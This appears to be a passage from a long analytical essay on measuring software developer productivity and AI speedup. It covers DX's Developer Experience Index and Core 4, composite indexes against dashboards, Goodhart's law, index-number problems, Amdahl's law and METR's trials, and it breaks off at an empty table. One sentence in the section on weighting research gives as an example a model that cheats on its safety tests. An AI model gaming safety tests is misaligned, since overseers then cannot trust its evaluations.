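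Forsgren and colleagues suggest that the result for feedback loops was weak because their two questions, about waiting for answers and for code reviews, dealt with how a developer works with a team, so the effects showed up only at the team level. But both questions also asked how often something happened, whereas most of the questions on cognitive load asked for a judgment. If mood was inflating the correlations, it would affect judgments more than frequencies, which could also explain the weak result. Two questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

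The authors acknowledge that DX's customers may care about developer experience more than most companies do, and they call for studies that follow developers over time. A stronger test of the slow-tests example would be to give faster test machines to a random half of the teams and compare the release records of both halves. The survey is too weak to support the claim in the article's discussion that there is "concrete evidence" that improving DevEx creates positive outcomes. It is also too weak to be the hard data that executives had been asking for, which is how GitHub, where Kalliamvakou worked, presented the study.

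### From many measures to an index

DX sells these measurements, software that collects workflow data, and benchmarks that compare customers with their industry. It therefore has a commercial interest in numbers that executives will want to buy, and it bases its claims about those numbers largely on its own data. DX lists the researchers who developed DORA, SPACE and DevEx among its advisors, and the software company Atlassian completed its purchase of DX in November 2025.

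By April 2024, less than a year after the DevEx paper, those executives wanted fewer numbers than the four overall measures DX had been giving customers, which included perceived speed and lost time. Isaac Noda, DX's product lead at the time, explains in *Introducing the Developer Experience Index* that customers increasingly asked for "a single metric" to report because it brings clarity and focus. The Developer Experience Index, or DXI, is a composite index, which combines several metrics into one score using fixed weights.

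The standard index covers 14 topics, including deep work, code review, documentation, planning, testing and ease of release. The score is the plain average of the survey results, so one topic has to rise by 14 points to raise the index by one. A rise in a team's documentation score and an equal fall in its deep work score would cancel out. The 2024 post adds that the average also includes any extra questions customers write themselves. DX leaves those questions out of industry comparisons, but it compares a company's new score with its previous one even when the questions have changed between surveys.

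Noda and Tacho argue for the index in *The One Number You Need to Increase ROI per Engineer*. (Laura Tacho was DX's chief technology officer, and ROI is return on investment.) They selected the 14 topics because managers can change them and they predict outcomes such as speed and quality. They argue that one combined score is less volatile than any single metric, and companies can still see all 14 results separately. The score's greatest attraction is that DX converts it into money. Noda and Tacho equate one extra point with 0.7% more efficiency, or about 17 minutes of a 40-hour week. In DX's current edition of the paper, the figure is 13 minutes per developer per week. At 13 minutes, a company with 1,000 developers that gained five points would save about 1,080 hours a week, the equivalent of 27 full-time people.

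That calculation depends on the accuracy of the 13-minute estimate. In a sample of 514, the index correlated at 0.79 with time lost and at between 0.52 and 0.61 with speed, ease of delivery, quality and engagement. In Beck, *Developer Productivity Metrics*, an interview that DX paid for, Abi Noda said that developers estimate their own lost time. DX's figures therefore have the same weakness as those in *DevEx in Action*, because developers report both the condition and the result. The correlation with lost time also doesn't establish that raising a particular team's score by one point would save it 13 minutes.

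Kent Beck, who created Extreme Programming, was also sceptical, because he doubted that most developers had ever worked in a really effective environment and thought they might not know how much time they were losing. Noda agreed but said that people do know what frustrates them, such as slow tests, and that DX uses objective measures alongside the survey for this reason. His answer supports using the survey to find problems more than it supports converting its scores into minutes. DX describes the index as a measure of productivity, but by the logic of the DevEx paper, its 14 topics are conditions that might affect productivity.

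### The DX Core 4

The index is one part of a larger scheme, the DX Core 4, which DX introduced in 2024 as a replacement for choosing among DORA, SPACE and DevEx. Abi Noda and Tacho led the work, and Storey, Greiler and Forsgren are co-authors of the white paper. It has four dimensions, each with a key metric:

- Speed: diffs per engineer, which is the number of pull requests divided by the number of developers.
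- Effectiveness: the Developer Experience Index.
- Quality: change failure rate, the DORA metric for deployments that go wrong.
- Impact: the percentage of time spent on new capabilities, as opposed to maintenance and support.

Each dimension also has secondary metrics, such as lead time for speed and revenue per engineer for impact. DX writes that the Core 4 "equally weights" speed and output metrics with the index and other experience data. But the white paper contains no formula for combining the four dimensions, so equal weighting can only mean equal prominence. The Core 4 is a dashboard of several metrics, one of which is a composite index.

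In a podcast about the launch, DX's Abi Noda recalled a technology chief at a large company whose team had followed DORA, SPACE and DevEx for years and still wanted to know how to measure productivity. The honest answer, "it depends", was not usable. Noda also knew of organisations that had spent months, sometimes more than a year, deciding what to measure. Managers of internal tools also needed figures to defend their budgets to finance chiefs, who, as Tacho put it, don't care about flaky tests.

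DX chose diffs per engineer over lead time as the key metric for speed because executives kept asking why lead time mattered, and because pull requests are easier to count consistently. Diffs per engineer is a version of the activity count that the SPACE article had warned about, and Noda admitted that the team felt conflicted about including it.

### The answer to the charge of inconsistency

The authors don't think they have gone back on their earlier advice. In the podcast, Tacho calls the four metrics "oppositional", meaning that they check one another. If a team split its work into tiny pull requests to raise its count, she would expect quality and impact to stay flat or fall. Noda adds that if the count started to harm the team's culture, the index would reflect it. DX also says that companies should pair diffs per engineer with a measure such as the index, attach no targets or rewards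 to it, explain it properly to developers, and never apply it to individuals. Tacho argues that SPACE is so broad that every metric fits into it, even keystrokes per minute, which she considers a bad one. So SPACE alone doesn't tell a company what to measure.

This is a good defence of the Core 4, because four metrics that cover activity, experience and reliability, with at least one from a survey, would satisfy the SPACE article's own rules. The last part of the defence also concedes a point that critics of SPACE might have made. The evidence that people rarely game the metrics is weaker. It comes from the experience of DX's customers and of two productivity specialists at LinkedIn, and companies that quietly set targets have little reason to tell DX.

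The defence is weaker for the index alone. Being able to look up the 14 scores is a safeguard, but DX's paper is called *The One Number You Need*, and an executive who accepts that title has no reason to look them up. Forsgren's position has also moved. In the SPACE article, she listed "one metric that matters" among the myths. *Developer Productivity Metrics* is Beck's account, but according to Neward's reading notes, the book Forsgren and Noda published in 2025 also recommends the index, as an example of linking technical metrics to business results.

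### Revisions in 2026

AI coding tools led DX to reconsider the Core 4, but Engineering Enablement's *Revisiting the DX Core 4 in the age of AI* (July 2026) keeps all four dimensions and their key metrics. It argues that AI changes how companies build software but not what they want from it, and that counts of AI use, such as tokens (the units of text an AI model processes), should help explain results rather than replace them.

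The pull request count is the metric most likely to change. DX found that AI tools raised it by roughly 7.8% in organisations that adopted them, much less than many headlines promise. In the *Research briefing with Brian Houck*, DX's Justin Reock said that the size of pull requests had almost doubled in a year, so a modest rise in the count can hide a much larger increase in the code people have to review. This worried Houck, who used to defend the count partly because the easiest way to inflate it was to make changes smaller. Engineering Enablement predicts that the count will become a secondary metric if developers move to writing specifications and leave the code to agents. It might be replaced by the time it takes an idea to reach customers, which Houck proposed in *EngThrive*.

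In the same briefing, Houck cited a study by the researcher Annie Vella that followed developers over time. As they became more likely to report that AI made them productive, they also became more likely to report that their experience was getting worse. Reock added that some of the companies furthest ahead with AI have some of the lowest index scores on DX's platform. Both speakers made these remarks in a webinar, without presenting the data. If they are right, a company could deliver more while its index fell, and the 13-minute conversion would show a loss. Houck suspects that such gains may not last, because poor experience can eventually drive people to leave and damage the code. He told listeners that "alarm bells should go off" if they ever found themselves reporting a single metric in isolation.

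DX has added another overall score. Computer Weekly's *Atlassian builds enriched AI‑native engineering with new functions in DX* describes an "agent experience" report, which collects information from AI agents about obstacles such as missing context or ambiguous instructions and gives each organisation one agent effectiveness score. In the briefing, Houck said he was still trying to work out how to survey agents effectively.

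## The argument that no single metric captures productivity

DX's overall scores go against advice that predates SPACE. In *No Single Metric Captures Productivity* (2019), Ciera Jaspan and Caitlin Sadowski argued that no metric adequately captures all of developer productivity and that looking for one is counterproductive. They wanted companies to design a set of metrics for each goal. Their chapter appeared in *Rethinking Productivity in Software Engineering*, edited by Sadowski and Zimmermann (2019). Zimmermann co-wrote the SPACE article two years later.

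A "single metric" can mean either one count used alone, such as pull requests merged, or one number calculated from many measurements, such as the Developer Experience Index. Evidence against the count isn't necessarily evidence against the calculated number, and a progress multiplier is more like the calculated number.

The argument has four premises:

1. Productivity has several distinct parts.
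2. Those parts can move in opposite directions.
3. Nobody has agreed weights for trading one part against another.
4. A single number distorts the work once people make it a target.

### Are the parts really distinct?

If every part of productivity rose and fell together, a company could measure only the part that was easiest to count. One way to check is to survey many people about each part and see how closely their answers correlate. Two research teams have done this with questions based on SPACE, and both found close correlations.

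*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022), a study by GitHub researchers, matched 2,047 survey responses from users of Copilot's free trial version to their usage logs. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot". One statement was about overall productivity, and the other 11 covered four of the SPACE dimensions. The researchers left out activity because they could measure it better from logs. Answers about different dimensions were highly correlated, so they averaged all 12 into one score, which they called a rough proxy for a much more complex concept.

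O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025) adapted the questionnaire for *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, which covers 868 people who program as part of their research, mostly at American universities. They used nine statements, including one on activity, and could calculate scores for 623 people. They also found high correlations and no obvious sign of several separate factors. They too averaged the answers, and each statement's correlation with that average was between 0.68 and 0.80.

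Those correlations look stronger than they are, because the average includes the statement itself. If k statements have an average correlation of r with one another, and their answers vary about equally, a statement's typical correlation with the overall average is √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k). For nine unrelated statements, this is already 0.33. The range that O'Brien and colleagues reported therefore implies a typical correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 between two statements. At 0.5, the answer to one statement accounts for a quarter of the variation in the answer to another. That is a substantial link, but some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences between the parts.

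Two things could explain a link of this size. There may be one underlying factor, so that a tool that suits a developer makes her faster, less frustrated and better at learning. Or the answers may show a halo effect, in which a person's general impression influences her answers to specific questions. A developer who likes Copilot might agree with every favourable statement about it without considering each one separately.

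O'Brien and colleagues suggest re-examining the five dimensions with factor analysis, which estimates how many underlying variables would account for a pattern of correlations. The analysis could show that the answers don't divide into five groups. But if respondents' overall opinion of the tool influenced all their answers (a halo effect), that would also look like a single factor, and factor analysis couldn't distinguish it from a real one. Telling them apart requires information from outside the questionnaire, or a question whose answer the tool shouldn't affect.

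| Test | If the tool really helps with everything | If a general impression colours the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each answer with logs, timed tasks or colleagues' ratings | Answers match the outside evidence on every part | Answers match one another much better than they match the outside evidence |
| Add a statement about something the tool can't affect, such as the quality of the office heating | Answers to it are unrelated to the others | People who like the tool agree with this statement too |
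| Give a random half of the teams a better version of the tool | Survey answers and outside measures all improve | Survey answers improve together, but outside measures barely change |

Nobody has yet run the full set of tests on SPACE questions, but the existing evidence points weakly towards a halo. Of the usage measures that Ziegler and colleagues tried, acceptance rate, the share of Copilot's suggestions that a developer accepts, correlated most strongly with the average survey score. The correlation was 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. That would be a poor result if acceptance rate measured real output, but it measures how people use the tool, so even perfectly accurate answers might not match it closely. Ziegler and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which developers liked Copilot although it had no measurable effect on how long they took to finish tasks.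 This is closer to what a halo would produce, but the experiment had only about 25 participants.

In the survey of scientists, the best predictor of the average score was how many lines of AI-written code a person typically accepted at once, with a correlation of 0.31. The correlation was still 0.28 after the researchers removed the statement about producing more lines. Scientists with less programming experience, and those who tested and reviewed their code less, also rated themselves as more productive with AI. These scientists may have been impressed by the amount of code on the screen, or beginners may really gain the most. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no data on the quality of the code.

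Even if a single factor were confirmed, it would show only that opinions about a tool form one factor, not that speed, reliability and teamwork do, because the statements in both surveys are about how a tool affects the respondent. Other evidence suggests that they don't, such as the weak link between satisfaction and time saved at BNY Mellon and the separate behaviour of change fail rate in DORA's first study. The premise that productivity has several parts is therefore reasonably well supported, although these surveys give little reason to think that there are exactly five.

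### Do the parts conflict?

Jaspan and Sadowski open their chapter with such a conflict at Apple. In 1982, managers there began recording how many lines of code each developer added to the software for the Lisa computer. Bill Atkinson, the main designer of the user interface, rewrote part of the graphics code so that it ran faster with about 2,000 fewer lines. He reported −2,000 for the week, and the managers soon stopped asking him for the figure.

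In the survey of 415 practitioners by Afroz and colleagues, frequent users of AI also reported gains in writing code more often than in checking it. Among them, 48.3% reported making more commits, compared with 7.9% of other respondents, and 55.9% reported closing more tasks and bugs, compared with 9.1%. But 84.3% of the frequent users said that AI hadn't reduced the time they spent reviewing code, and 67.4% saw no improvement in the share of their tests that passed. One respondent complained that AI helped colleagues produce text and code faster but left other people spending disproportionately more time correcting it. These are self-reports, and frequent users may differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

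The main evidence against the premise that speed and stability can conflict comes from DORA, whose researchers found that the best organisations did well on both. The premise only requires that conflicts sometimes happen, and they do. DORA's finding is compatible with this because comparisons between companies reflect long-term differences between them. A company that has spent years building good automated tests can release often and break little, but a team with poor tests that has to double its releases by the end of the month will probably skip some checks.

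Jaspan and Green (2024), who both work on engineering productivity at Google, told a conference that a single metric doesn't reflect trade-offs that companies have to keep evaluating. Their objection works well against a count of commits, which leaves out reviewers' extra hours, but less well against a number that combines commits and review time. If commits rise by 20% and review time rises too, listing the two changes separately doesn't tell a manager whether the team is better off overall. A combined number would, if she knew how much each part should count.

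### Can anybody supply the weights?

Suppose a company scores two teams out of ten for speed and quality and wants to combine the two scores.

| | Speed | Quality | Equal weights | 0.3 for speed, 0.7 for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 8 | 4 | **6.0** | 5.2 |
| Team B | 5 | 6 | 5.5 | **5.7** |

Team A has the higher combined score when speed and quality have equal weights, but team B has the higher score when the weight on speed is below 0.4. Team A is 3 points ahead on speed and 2 points behind on quality, so the company should prefer it only if a point of quality is worth less than 1.5 points of speed. More accurate scores wouldn't settle how much a point of quality is worth, because that depends on what the company values.

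The ranking from an equally weighted average depends on the scale used for each measure, so equal weighting is not a neutral choice. If the company had marked speed out of five, team A would have scored 4 for speed and team B 2.5. The plain averages would then be 4.0 for team A and 4.25 for team B, and the ranking would reverse although neither team had changed.

Real indexes have the same problem. The United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI) combines health, education and income into one score for each country. Fleurbaey (2026) explains in *On dashboards and indicators* that the index's designers chose equal weights because they had no particular reason to choose unequal ones, a rationale he calls the Laplace principle. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) tested other weights and found that more than two-thirds of the improvements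 countries made on the index between 1980 and 2013 weren't robust to the alternatives they selected.

Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, coined the term "mashup index" for indexes with this weakness. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2012) defines a mashup index as a composite whose design gets little or no guidance from existing theory and practice, so its producer is essentially free to make the many choices involved. Ravallion accepts that such indexes give clear rankings and that combining several measurements may reduce the effect of errors in each. But their meaning is often unclear, and he doubts that they add much to a dashboard that tracks each component separately.

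By Ravallion's definition, most combined scores for developers are probably mashups. DX chose the topics in its Developer Experience Index because they predict outcomes, but that doesn't justify giving documentation and deep work equal weight. *SpaceX* (Eser, Borup and colleagues, 2025) is more ambitious and combines all five SPACE dimensions into a measure of an individual developer's productivity. It reports statistically significant metrics for every dimension and acknowledges that each metric was limited. Statistical significance can help show that a metric is related to its dimension, but not how much well-being a company should give up for more activity.

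The best reply to this premise is that economists routinely measure productivity with a single number. They divide gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, by the hours people worked. Flour and haircuts have no natural common unit, but market prices provide one. If a haircut costs $20 and a kilo of flour costs $1, the haircut counts for as much as 20 kilos of flour. That weighting reflects buyers' choices rather than a statistician's arbitrary one, because people who buy haircuts could have spent the money on flour.

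Prices work well as weights only for things that people buy and sell. GDP leaves out unpaid care at home and doesn't subtract the damage from pollution. Inside a software company, hardly anything has a price. Customers pay for the whole payments program, not for a code review or one deletion of 1,500 lines. A company can still estimate some prices. If a day's delay costs the payments business $2,000 in lost sales and an outage costs $30,000, the company should accept up to 15 days of delay to avoid one outage. That weight is defensible, but it applies only to this company and these two outcomes.

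Research is a harder case because its main product is knowledge, which companies often keep to themselves. An AI company could use revenue to measure value, but revenue arrives months later and depends on marketing, competitors and computing power as well as on ideas. The company could instead adapt a method that Fleurbaey recommends for measuring well-being, which converts every dimension into units of one of them, usually income. In AI research, that unit could be computing power. If a new training method produced a model as good as the last one with half the computing power, the company could value the method as much as a doubling of its computing power and add up other improvements on the same scale.

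One way to measure a research improvement is by the amount of computing power that would have been as good. This would work for improvements that a company could also have bought with more computing power, which covers much of the work on training. It would work badly for a discovery that a model cheats on its safety tests, since it is hard to name an amount of computing power that would be a fair substitute. Somebody would also have to decide what "as good" means, and a company that judges models by their coding would get different answers from one that judges them by their scientific reasoning.

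Fleurbaey also suggests estimating weights from people's preferences. A company could show its research managers pairs of outcomes, such as a faster model and a more reliable one, and infer the weights from their choices. This would give a meaningful index of what those managers want. Regulators would probably choose differently, so weights can exist for a particular group and purpose even though no one set suits everybody.

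### Indexes against dashboards

Economists debated whether a single metric could describe a whole country long before software companies had the same debate about teams. In 2008, French president Nicolas Sarkozy asked Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on what GDP leaves out. Their 2009 report argued for separate measures using the example of a car, where a gauge that added the speed to the amount of fuel left would be useless because the driver needs to see both.

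In passages that Fleurbaey quotes, the commission criticizes both large dashboards and composite indexes. The dashboards are a jumble, and most don't show which indicators matter more or how one affects another. They also lack the "powerful attraction of a single headline figure" that helped make GDP a success. Designers of composite indexes usually publish the weights but seldom justify the value judgments behind them. The commission recommended that statistical offices publish enough information for people to build different indexes for different questions.

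The chairs of the expert group that continued this work went further in a later report for the OECD, writing that no single metric would ever be a good measure of a country's health, even if one looked only at the economy, and that a dashboard should guide policy. *Composite indices of development*, a book chapter, accepts that a collection of indicators is necessary but argues that people also need a summary number.

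Fleurbaey thinks that choosing between a dashboard and an index is a mistake, and that the two should always go together. Someone who uses a dashboard still has to make decisions, and if those decisions are consistent with one another, they amount to a ranking of the dimensions. If a manager can fund only one of the two teams and picks team B based on the scores, she has valued a point of quality at more than 1.5 points of speed, even if she never thought about it that way. Without an index, these weights stay hidden, so nobody can criticise them. An index without its components is also of little use, since people who see it fall will want to know why.

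This is a strong argument against the idea that dashboards avoid weights, but it has limits. Some decisions don't need weights. For example, a third team that scored 4 for speed and 3 for quality would rank behind both of the others whatever weights the manager used. The argument also assumes consistent decisions, but a committee whose members have different priorities may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when it votes on each pair. And a manager may learn what she values only by looking at particular cases, so weights she wrote down in January might be a poor guide to her considered judgment in June. Fleurbaey doesn't want one official index. He thinks each reasonable school of thought about a good society should have its own, along with a dashboard showing its components.

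People who do build an index can follow the 2008 handbook on composite indicators from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which divides the job into ten steps. Designers first develop a theory of what they are measuring, then choose data, put the data on comparable scales, and set the weights. Afterwards they vary those choices to see whether the results change. In the two-team example, the company would learn from this check that team A is ahead only when speed has a weight above 0.4.

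The handbook also discusses how far a high score on one component should offset a low score on another. A weighted average lets a high score fully offset a low one. If the company instead multiplied the two scores and took the square root, team A would get 5.7 and team B 5.5. Team A's lead would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.2 because this method penalises uneven scores.

### What happens when the number becomes a target?

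Goodhart's law describes what happens to a measure that people make into a target, and a model that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991 explains why. It concerns a worker with more than one task. Here is a simple version, applied to the payments developer:

1. Her employer wants two things from her, new features and reliable code. She decides how much effort to put into each, and the more she puts into one, the more tiring she finds the other.
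2. The employer can't see her effort. It has a rough measure of her work on features, such as pull requests, and no measure of her work on reliability.
3. The employer pays her a salary, plus a bonus for each measured unit of feature work.
4. As the bonus rises, she puts more effort into features and takes some of it from reliability.
5. The employer therefore does best with a smaller bonus than it would offer if features were all it cared about.

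The best bonus is (F − sR) / (1 + N). F and R are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on features and on reliability, respectively. The developer gives up s units of reliability work for each extra unit of feature work. N grows with how much luck affects the measure and with the developer's dislike of unpredictable pay.

Suppose luck plays no part (N is zero) and both kinds of effort are worth $10 a unit. If she gives up half a unit of reliability for each unit of features, the best bonus is $5 instead of $10. If reliability is worth $20 a unit, the best bonus is zero, and above $20 the employer would lose money with any bonus. In a more extreme version of the model, the worker doesn't mind how she divides her effort, so even a tiny bonus pulls all of it into the measured task. Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why employers so often pay a fixed salary even when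 they could measure part of the work. One of their examples was paying teachers for their pupils' test scores.

In this model, the harm comes from rewarding the pull request count. The count contains the same information as before, and the employer could record it without harm if no pay depended on it. Forsgren and colleagues would object, plausibly, that employees treat any published metric as a signal of what the company values. But this premise is still about how companies use a number, so it can't show that the number is meaningless.

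Defenders of single scores can also reply that companies game dashboards too. If the payments team had targets for pull requests, change fail rate and a survey score, it could split its changes into small pieces, stop recording minor failures, and remind everyone before the survey that bad results lead to awkward meetings. All three metrics would improve while customers noticed no change, or more errors. Three metrics that check one another are harder to game than one, but any task that no metric covers, such as helping a new colleague, would still get less attention.

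The multitask model supports this reply. If the employer found a measure of reliability, it would pay a bonus for each task, and the worker's pay would be a weighted sum of the two measures, which is a composite index expressed in dollars. With perfectly accurate measures, the best weights would be the values of the two tasks to the employer. The model therefore gives a reason to measure all the important tasks and weight them correctly, but no reason to prefer a dashboard to an index that covers the same things.

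Ziegler and colleagues describe how their own best metric, acceptance rate, could go wrong. Copilot's maker could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other. Developers would accept two suggestions instead of one without rejecting many more, so the acceptance rate would rise while users gained nothing. Raising the overall rate could also favour the most popular programming languages at the expense of people who use others. They propose breaking the results down by group and refusing changes that raise the total but make things worse for some users. In effect, they would keep the single number and check it against a small set of group results.

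### Which conclusion survives

There is strong evidence that no activity count is enough to measure productivity, even though the survey answers correlate with one another. In the Copilot study, the number of suggestions a developer accepted correlated at only 0.11 with the average survey score, so even if that score measured one real factor, the count would measure it poorly.

The claim that no single number can be meaningful is much harder to defend, because it has clear counterexamples. If two groups do the same task to the same standard, and one takes 10 hours and the other takes 5, "twice as fast" is meaningful and needs no weights because the output is the same. GDP per hour does need weights, and prices provide them for most of what it covers. A company can also produce a number that is meaningful for its own decisions if it states its weights and shows that its conclusions hold under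 reasonable changes to them.

A more defensible version of the argument from the OECD report and software researchers falls between these two claims: no single number can serve everyone for every purpose. People disagree about what to value, and better measurements won't end that disagreement. This doesn't rule out a single figure for the effect of AI on research, but whoever publishes one should say what it counts as progress, since a company that counted only test scores and one that also counted safety could report different figures for the same year's work.

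## Different quantities that are all reported as a speedup

Two companies that value the same things could still publish speedup figures that measure different quantities. A company that says AI has made its programmers "three times faster" may mean that they finish a given task in a third of the time, that they could do last year's work in a third of a year, that they merge three times as many changes, or that they deliver three times as much software that people use. For one person in one month, these four figures can easily differ by a factor of five.

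### Four ratios

*Task speedup* compares the time for a single, fixed piece of work:

task speedup = hours for the task without AI ÷ hours for the same task with AI

A bug that takes three hours to fix by hand and one hour with AI gives a task speedup of 3x. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR used a randomised trial to estimate how AI affects task time.

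*Time saved on the old workload* covers everything a person did in a typical period before AI, including the parts that AI doesn't help with:

old-workload speedup = hours for all the old tasks without AI ÷ hours for all the old tasks with AI

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a poll that asked for something close to this figure. In March, 130 members of the company's research teams compared their output using Mythos Preview, then its newest model, with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The median answer was about 4x. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

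*Growth in output volume* compares counts:

volume growth = units produced per person with AI ÷ units produced per person without AI

A speedup may be measured in lines of code, commits or pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer.

*Growth in finished results of value* is what most readers think they are getting:

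value growth = value of finished work with AI ÷ value of finished work without AI

Researchers approximate it by counting something near the end of the process. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used software releases and the number of people who used new apps.

Percentages add confusion because headlines use "80% faster" for two different quantities. If AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5x, but if it raises output by 80%, output is 1.8x what it was.

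### One researcher and two workloads

Suppose a researcher works 100 hours a fortnight, 50 on writing code and 50 on judgement, such as choosing experiments and deciding whether a result is real. AI then makes her coding 10 times faster but doesn't help her judgement.

Her old workload now takes 55 hours, 5 of coding and 50 of judgement, so the old-workload speedup is 100 ÷ 55, or 1.82x.

But she doesn't stop working after 55 hours. Suppose she still splits her 100 hours equally between coding and judgement. She now does 500 hours' worth of her old coding in 50 hours, and as much judgement as before in the other 50. Without AI, that output would have taken her 550 hours, so the speedup on her new workload is 5.5x.

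Both calculations are correct. The first counts coding as half of the work, because it was half of the old fortnight, and the second counts it as 500 of 550 hours, or 91%.

Economists call this the index-number problem, and they first met it when measuring prices. To work out how much the cost of living has fallen, a statistician prices a basket of goods, using either what people bought last year or what they buy now. When one good becomes much cheaper, people usually buy more of it, so the new basket shows a larger fall in prices. In the researcher's case, hours take the place of prices, and AI has cut an hour's worth of coding to six minutes. An index that uses the old basket is a Laspeyres index, and one that uses the new basket is a Paasche index. The economist Irving Fisher recommended their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which here is √(1.82 × 5.5), or 3.16x.

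In May, METR (2026) applied this reasoning to AI in *Task Substitution and Uplift*, using "uplift" for the effect of AI on productivity. It argues that uplift on old tasks should be no larger than uplift in value, which in turn should be no larger than uplift on new tasks. The researcher's own choices show why:

1. With AI, she could have done her old fortnight's work 1.82 times over in 100 hours. She chose a different mix, so that mix must be worth at least 1.82 times the old output to her.
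2. Without AI, she could have produced a small version of her new mix, 1/5.5 of it, in 100 hours. She chose the old mix instead, so the old output must have been worth at least 1/5.5 of the new. The new output is therefore worth at most 5.5 times the old.

The argument assumes that she chooses well by the standards of whoever is asking, and that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles its value. The second assumption is doubtful in research, where people usually learn less from the twentieth variation on an experiment than from the first.

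The true value lies between 1.82x and 5.5x, depending on how well extra coding can replace judgement. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, the researcher needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. When it is 1, she keeps dividing her hours as before, and when it is above 1, she moves hours towards coding. If she divides her time in the best way, the value of her work grows by a factor of (½ × 10^(σ − 1) + ½)^(1/(σ − 1)), which approaches √10 as σ approaches 1.

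| Elasticity | Hours she now spends coding, of 100 | Old workload | Value | New workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.82x | 1.82x | 1.82x |
| 0.25 | 15 | 1.82x | 2.03x | 2.36x |
| 1 | 50 | 1.82x | 3.16x | 5.50x |
| 2 | 91 | 1.82x | 5.50x | 9.18x |

Fisher's geometric mean is exact when the elasticity is 1 and close at 0.25, where it gives 2.07x. At 2 it gives 4.09x, well below the true 5.5x. Changes in how people spend their time are therefore useful evidence of how much they have gained. A researcher whose coding became 10 times faster and who now codes for 15 hours instead of 50 has probably gained much less than one who still codes for 50.

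Speedups measured on the old and new workloads can differ greatly when a tool makes a minor activity take almost no time. Suppose a programmer spends 2% of her time writing automated tests and writes about 50 a month. She then adopts a tool that can generate a million a month. At her old pace, those tests would have taken 20,000 months at 2% of her time, or 400 months of full-time work, so the tool seems to have saved her 33 years in a single month. On her old workload, the speedup is only 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.02x, even if the tool eliminates test writing entirely. The 1.02x figure is much closer to what she has gained, because the millionth test will catch almost nothing that the first few thousand missed. The 400-month estimate is also unrealistic because, if she had really needed a million repetitive tests, she would have written a small program to produce them.

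*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), the mathematical companion to METR's argument, uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for cases in which uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds uplift in value. Not every new task is like this. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, which was clearly worth something. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save the company four years of work.

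### Why the slowest step sets the limit

The old-workload speedup has a ceiling, which computer scientists know as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in the 1960s to describe the limits of running programs on many processors at once. The derivation is short:

1. Let the whole workload take 1 unit of time without AI. AI speeds up a share p of it, and the remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before.
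2. If AI makes the first part A times faster, that part now takes p/A.
3. The whole workload now takes (1 − p) + p/A.
4. The speedup is therefore 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/A).

As A grows, p/A approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). The researcher's coding share is one half, so her speedup can't exceed 2x. Making coding 10 times faster gives her 1.82x, and making it 100 times faster gives her 1.98x. With coding 10 times faster, judgement takes up 50 of the 55 hours, so she would then gain far more from a tool that made her judgement 1.5 times faster than from even faster coding. That tool would cut the total to about 38 hours, a speedup of 2.6x.

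The share of the work that is coding (p) therefore often matters more than the coding speedup (A). If coding were 90% of the job, the same tenfold gain would give an overall speedup of 5.3x, with a limit of 10x however fast coding became. People who disagree about how much AI speeds up research may agree about how much it speeds up coding and disagree only about how much of research is coding.

The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so a researcher can exceed the speedup it predicts by changing the list. If she can run 20 cheap experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run, she replaces judgement with coding, and the table above shows that her output could then be worth more than twice as much.

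The limit can be stricter for a group, because Amdahl's law assumes that hours saved on one step can go to the others, which is easy when one person does both. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and a separate group of reviewers can check 25. If AI lets the writers produce 200, the company still merges only 25, a gain of 1.25x, and the other 175 wait. To do better, it would have to move writers to reviewing or review less carefully. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law and reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its engineers produce more code. Computing time is a similar limit in AI research.

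The same logic reduces large task speedups to small gains across an economy. Anthropic's economic researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations with its users and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. In its May article, METR works through an estimate of this type, in which Claude cuts task time by 80%, a 5x speedup. METR assumes an elasticity of 1 and applies Hulten's theorem, which multiplies the share of work affected by the logarithm of the speedup. With a share of about 0.11, output rises by only around 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the 5x speedup comes from the particular things people asked Claude to do, each of which is only part of a broader occupational task.

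### Timing the same task: METR's trials

Becker and colleagues wanted a measure that wordier code or smaller pull requests couldn't inflate, so they fixed the tasks before deciding which ones could be done with AI. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs and features to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers finished 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the Cursor code editor and the Claude models of the time.

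The measured effect was S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1, adjusted for how long the developers had expected each task to take. A negative S means AI saved time.

| Source | Change in time | As a task speedup |
|---|---|---|
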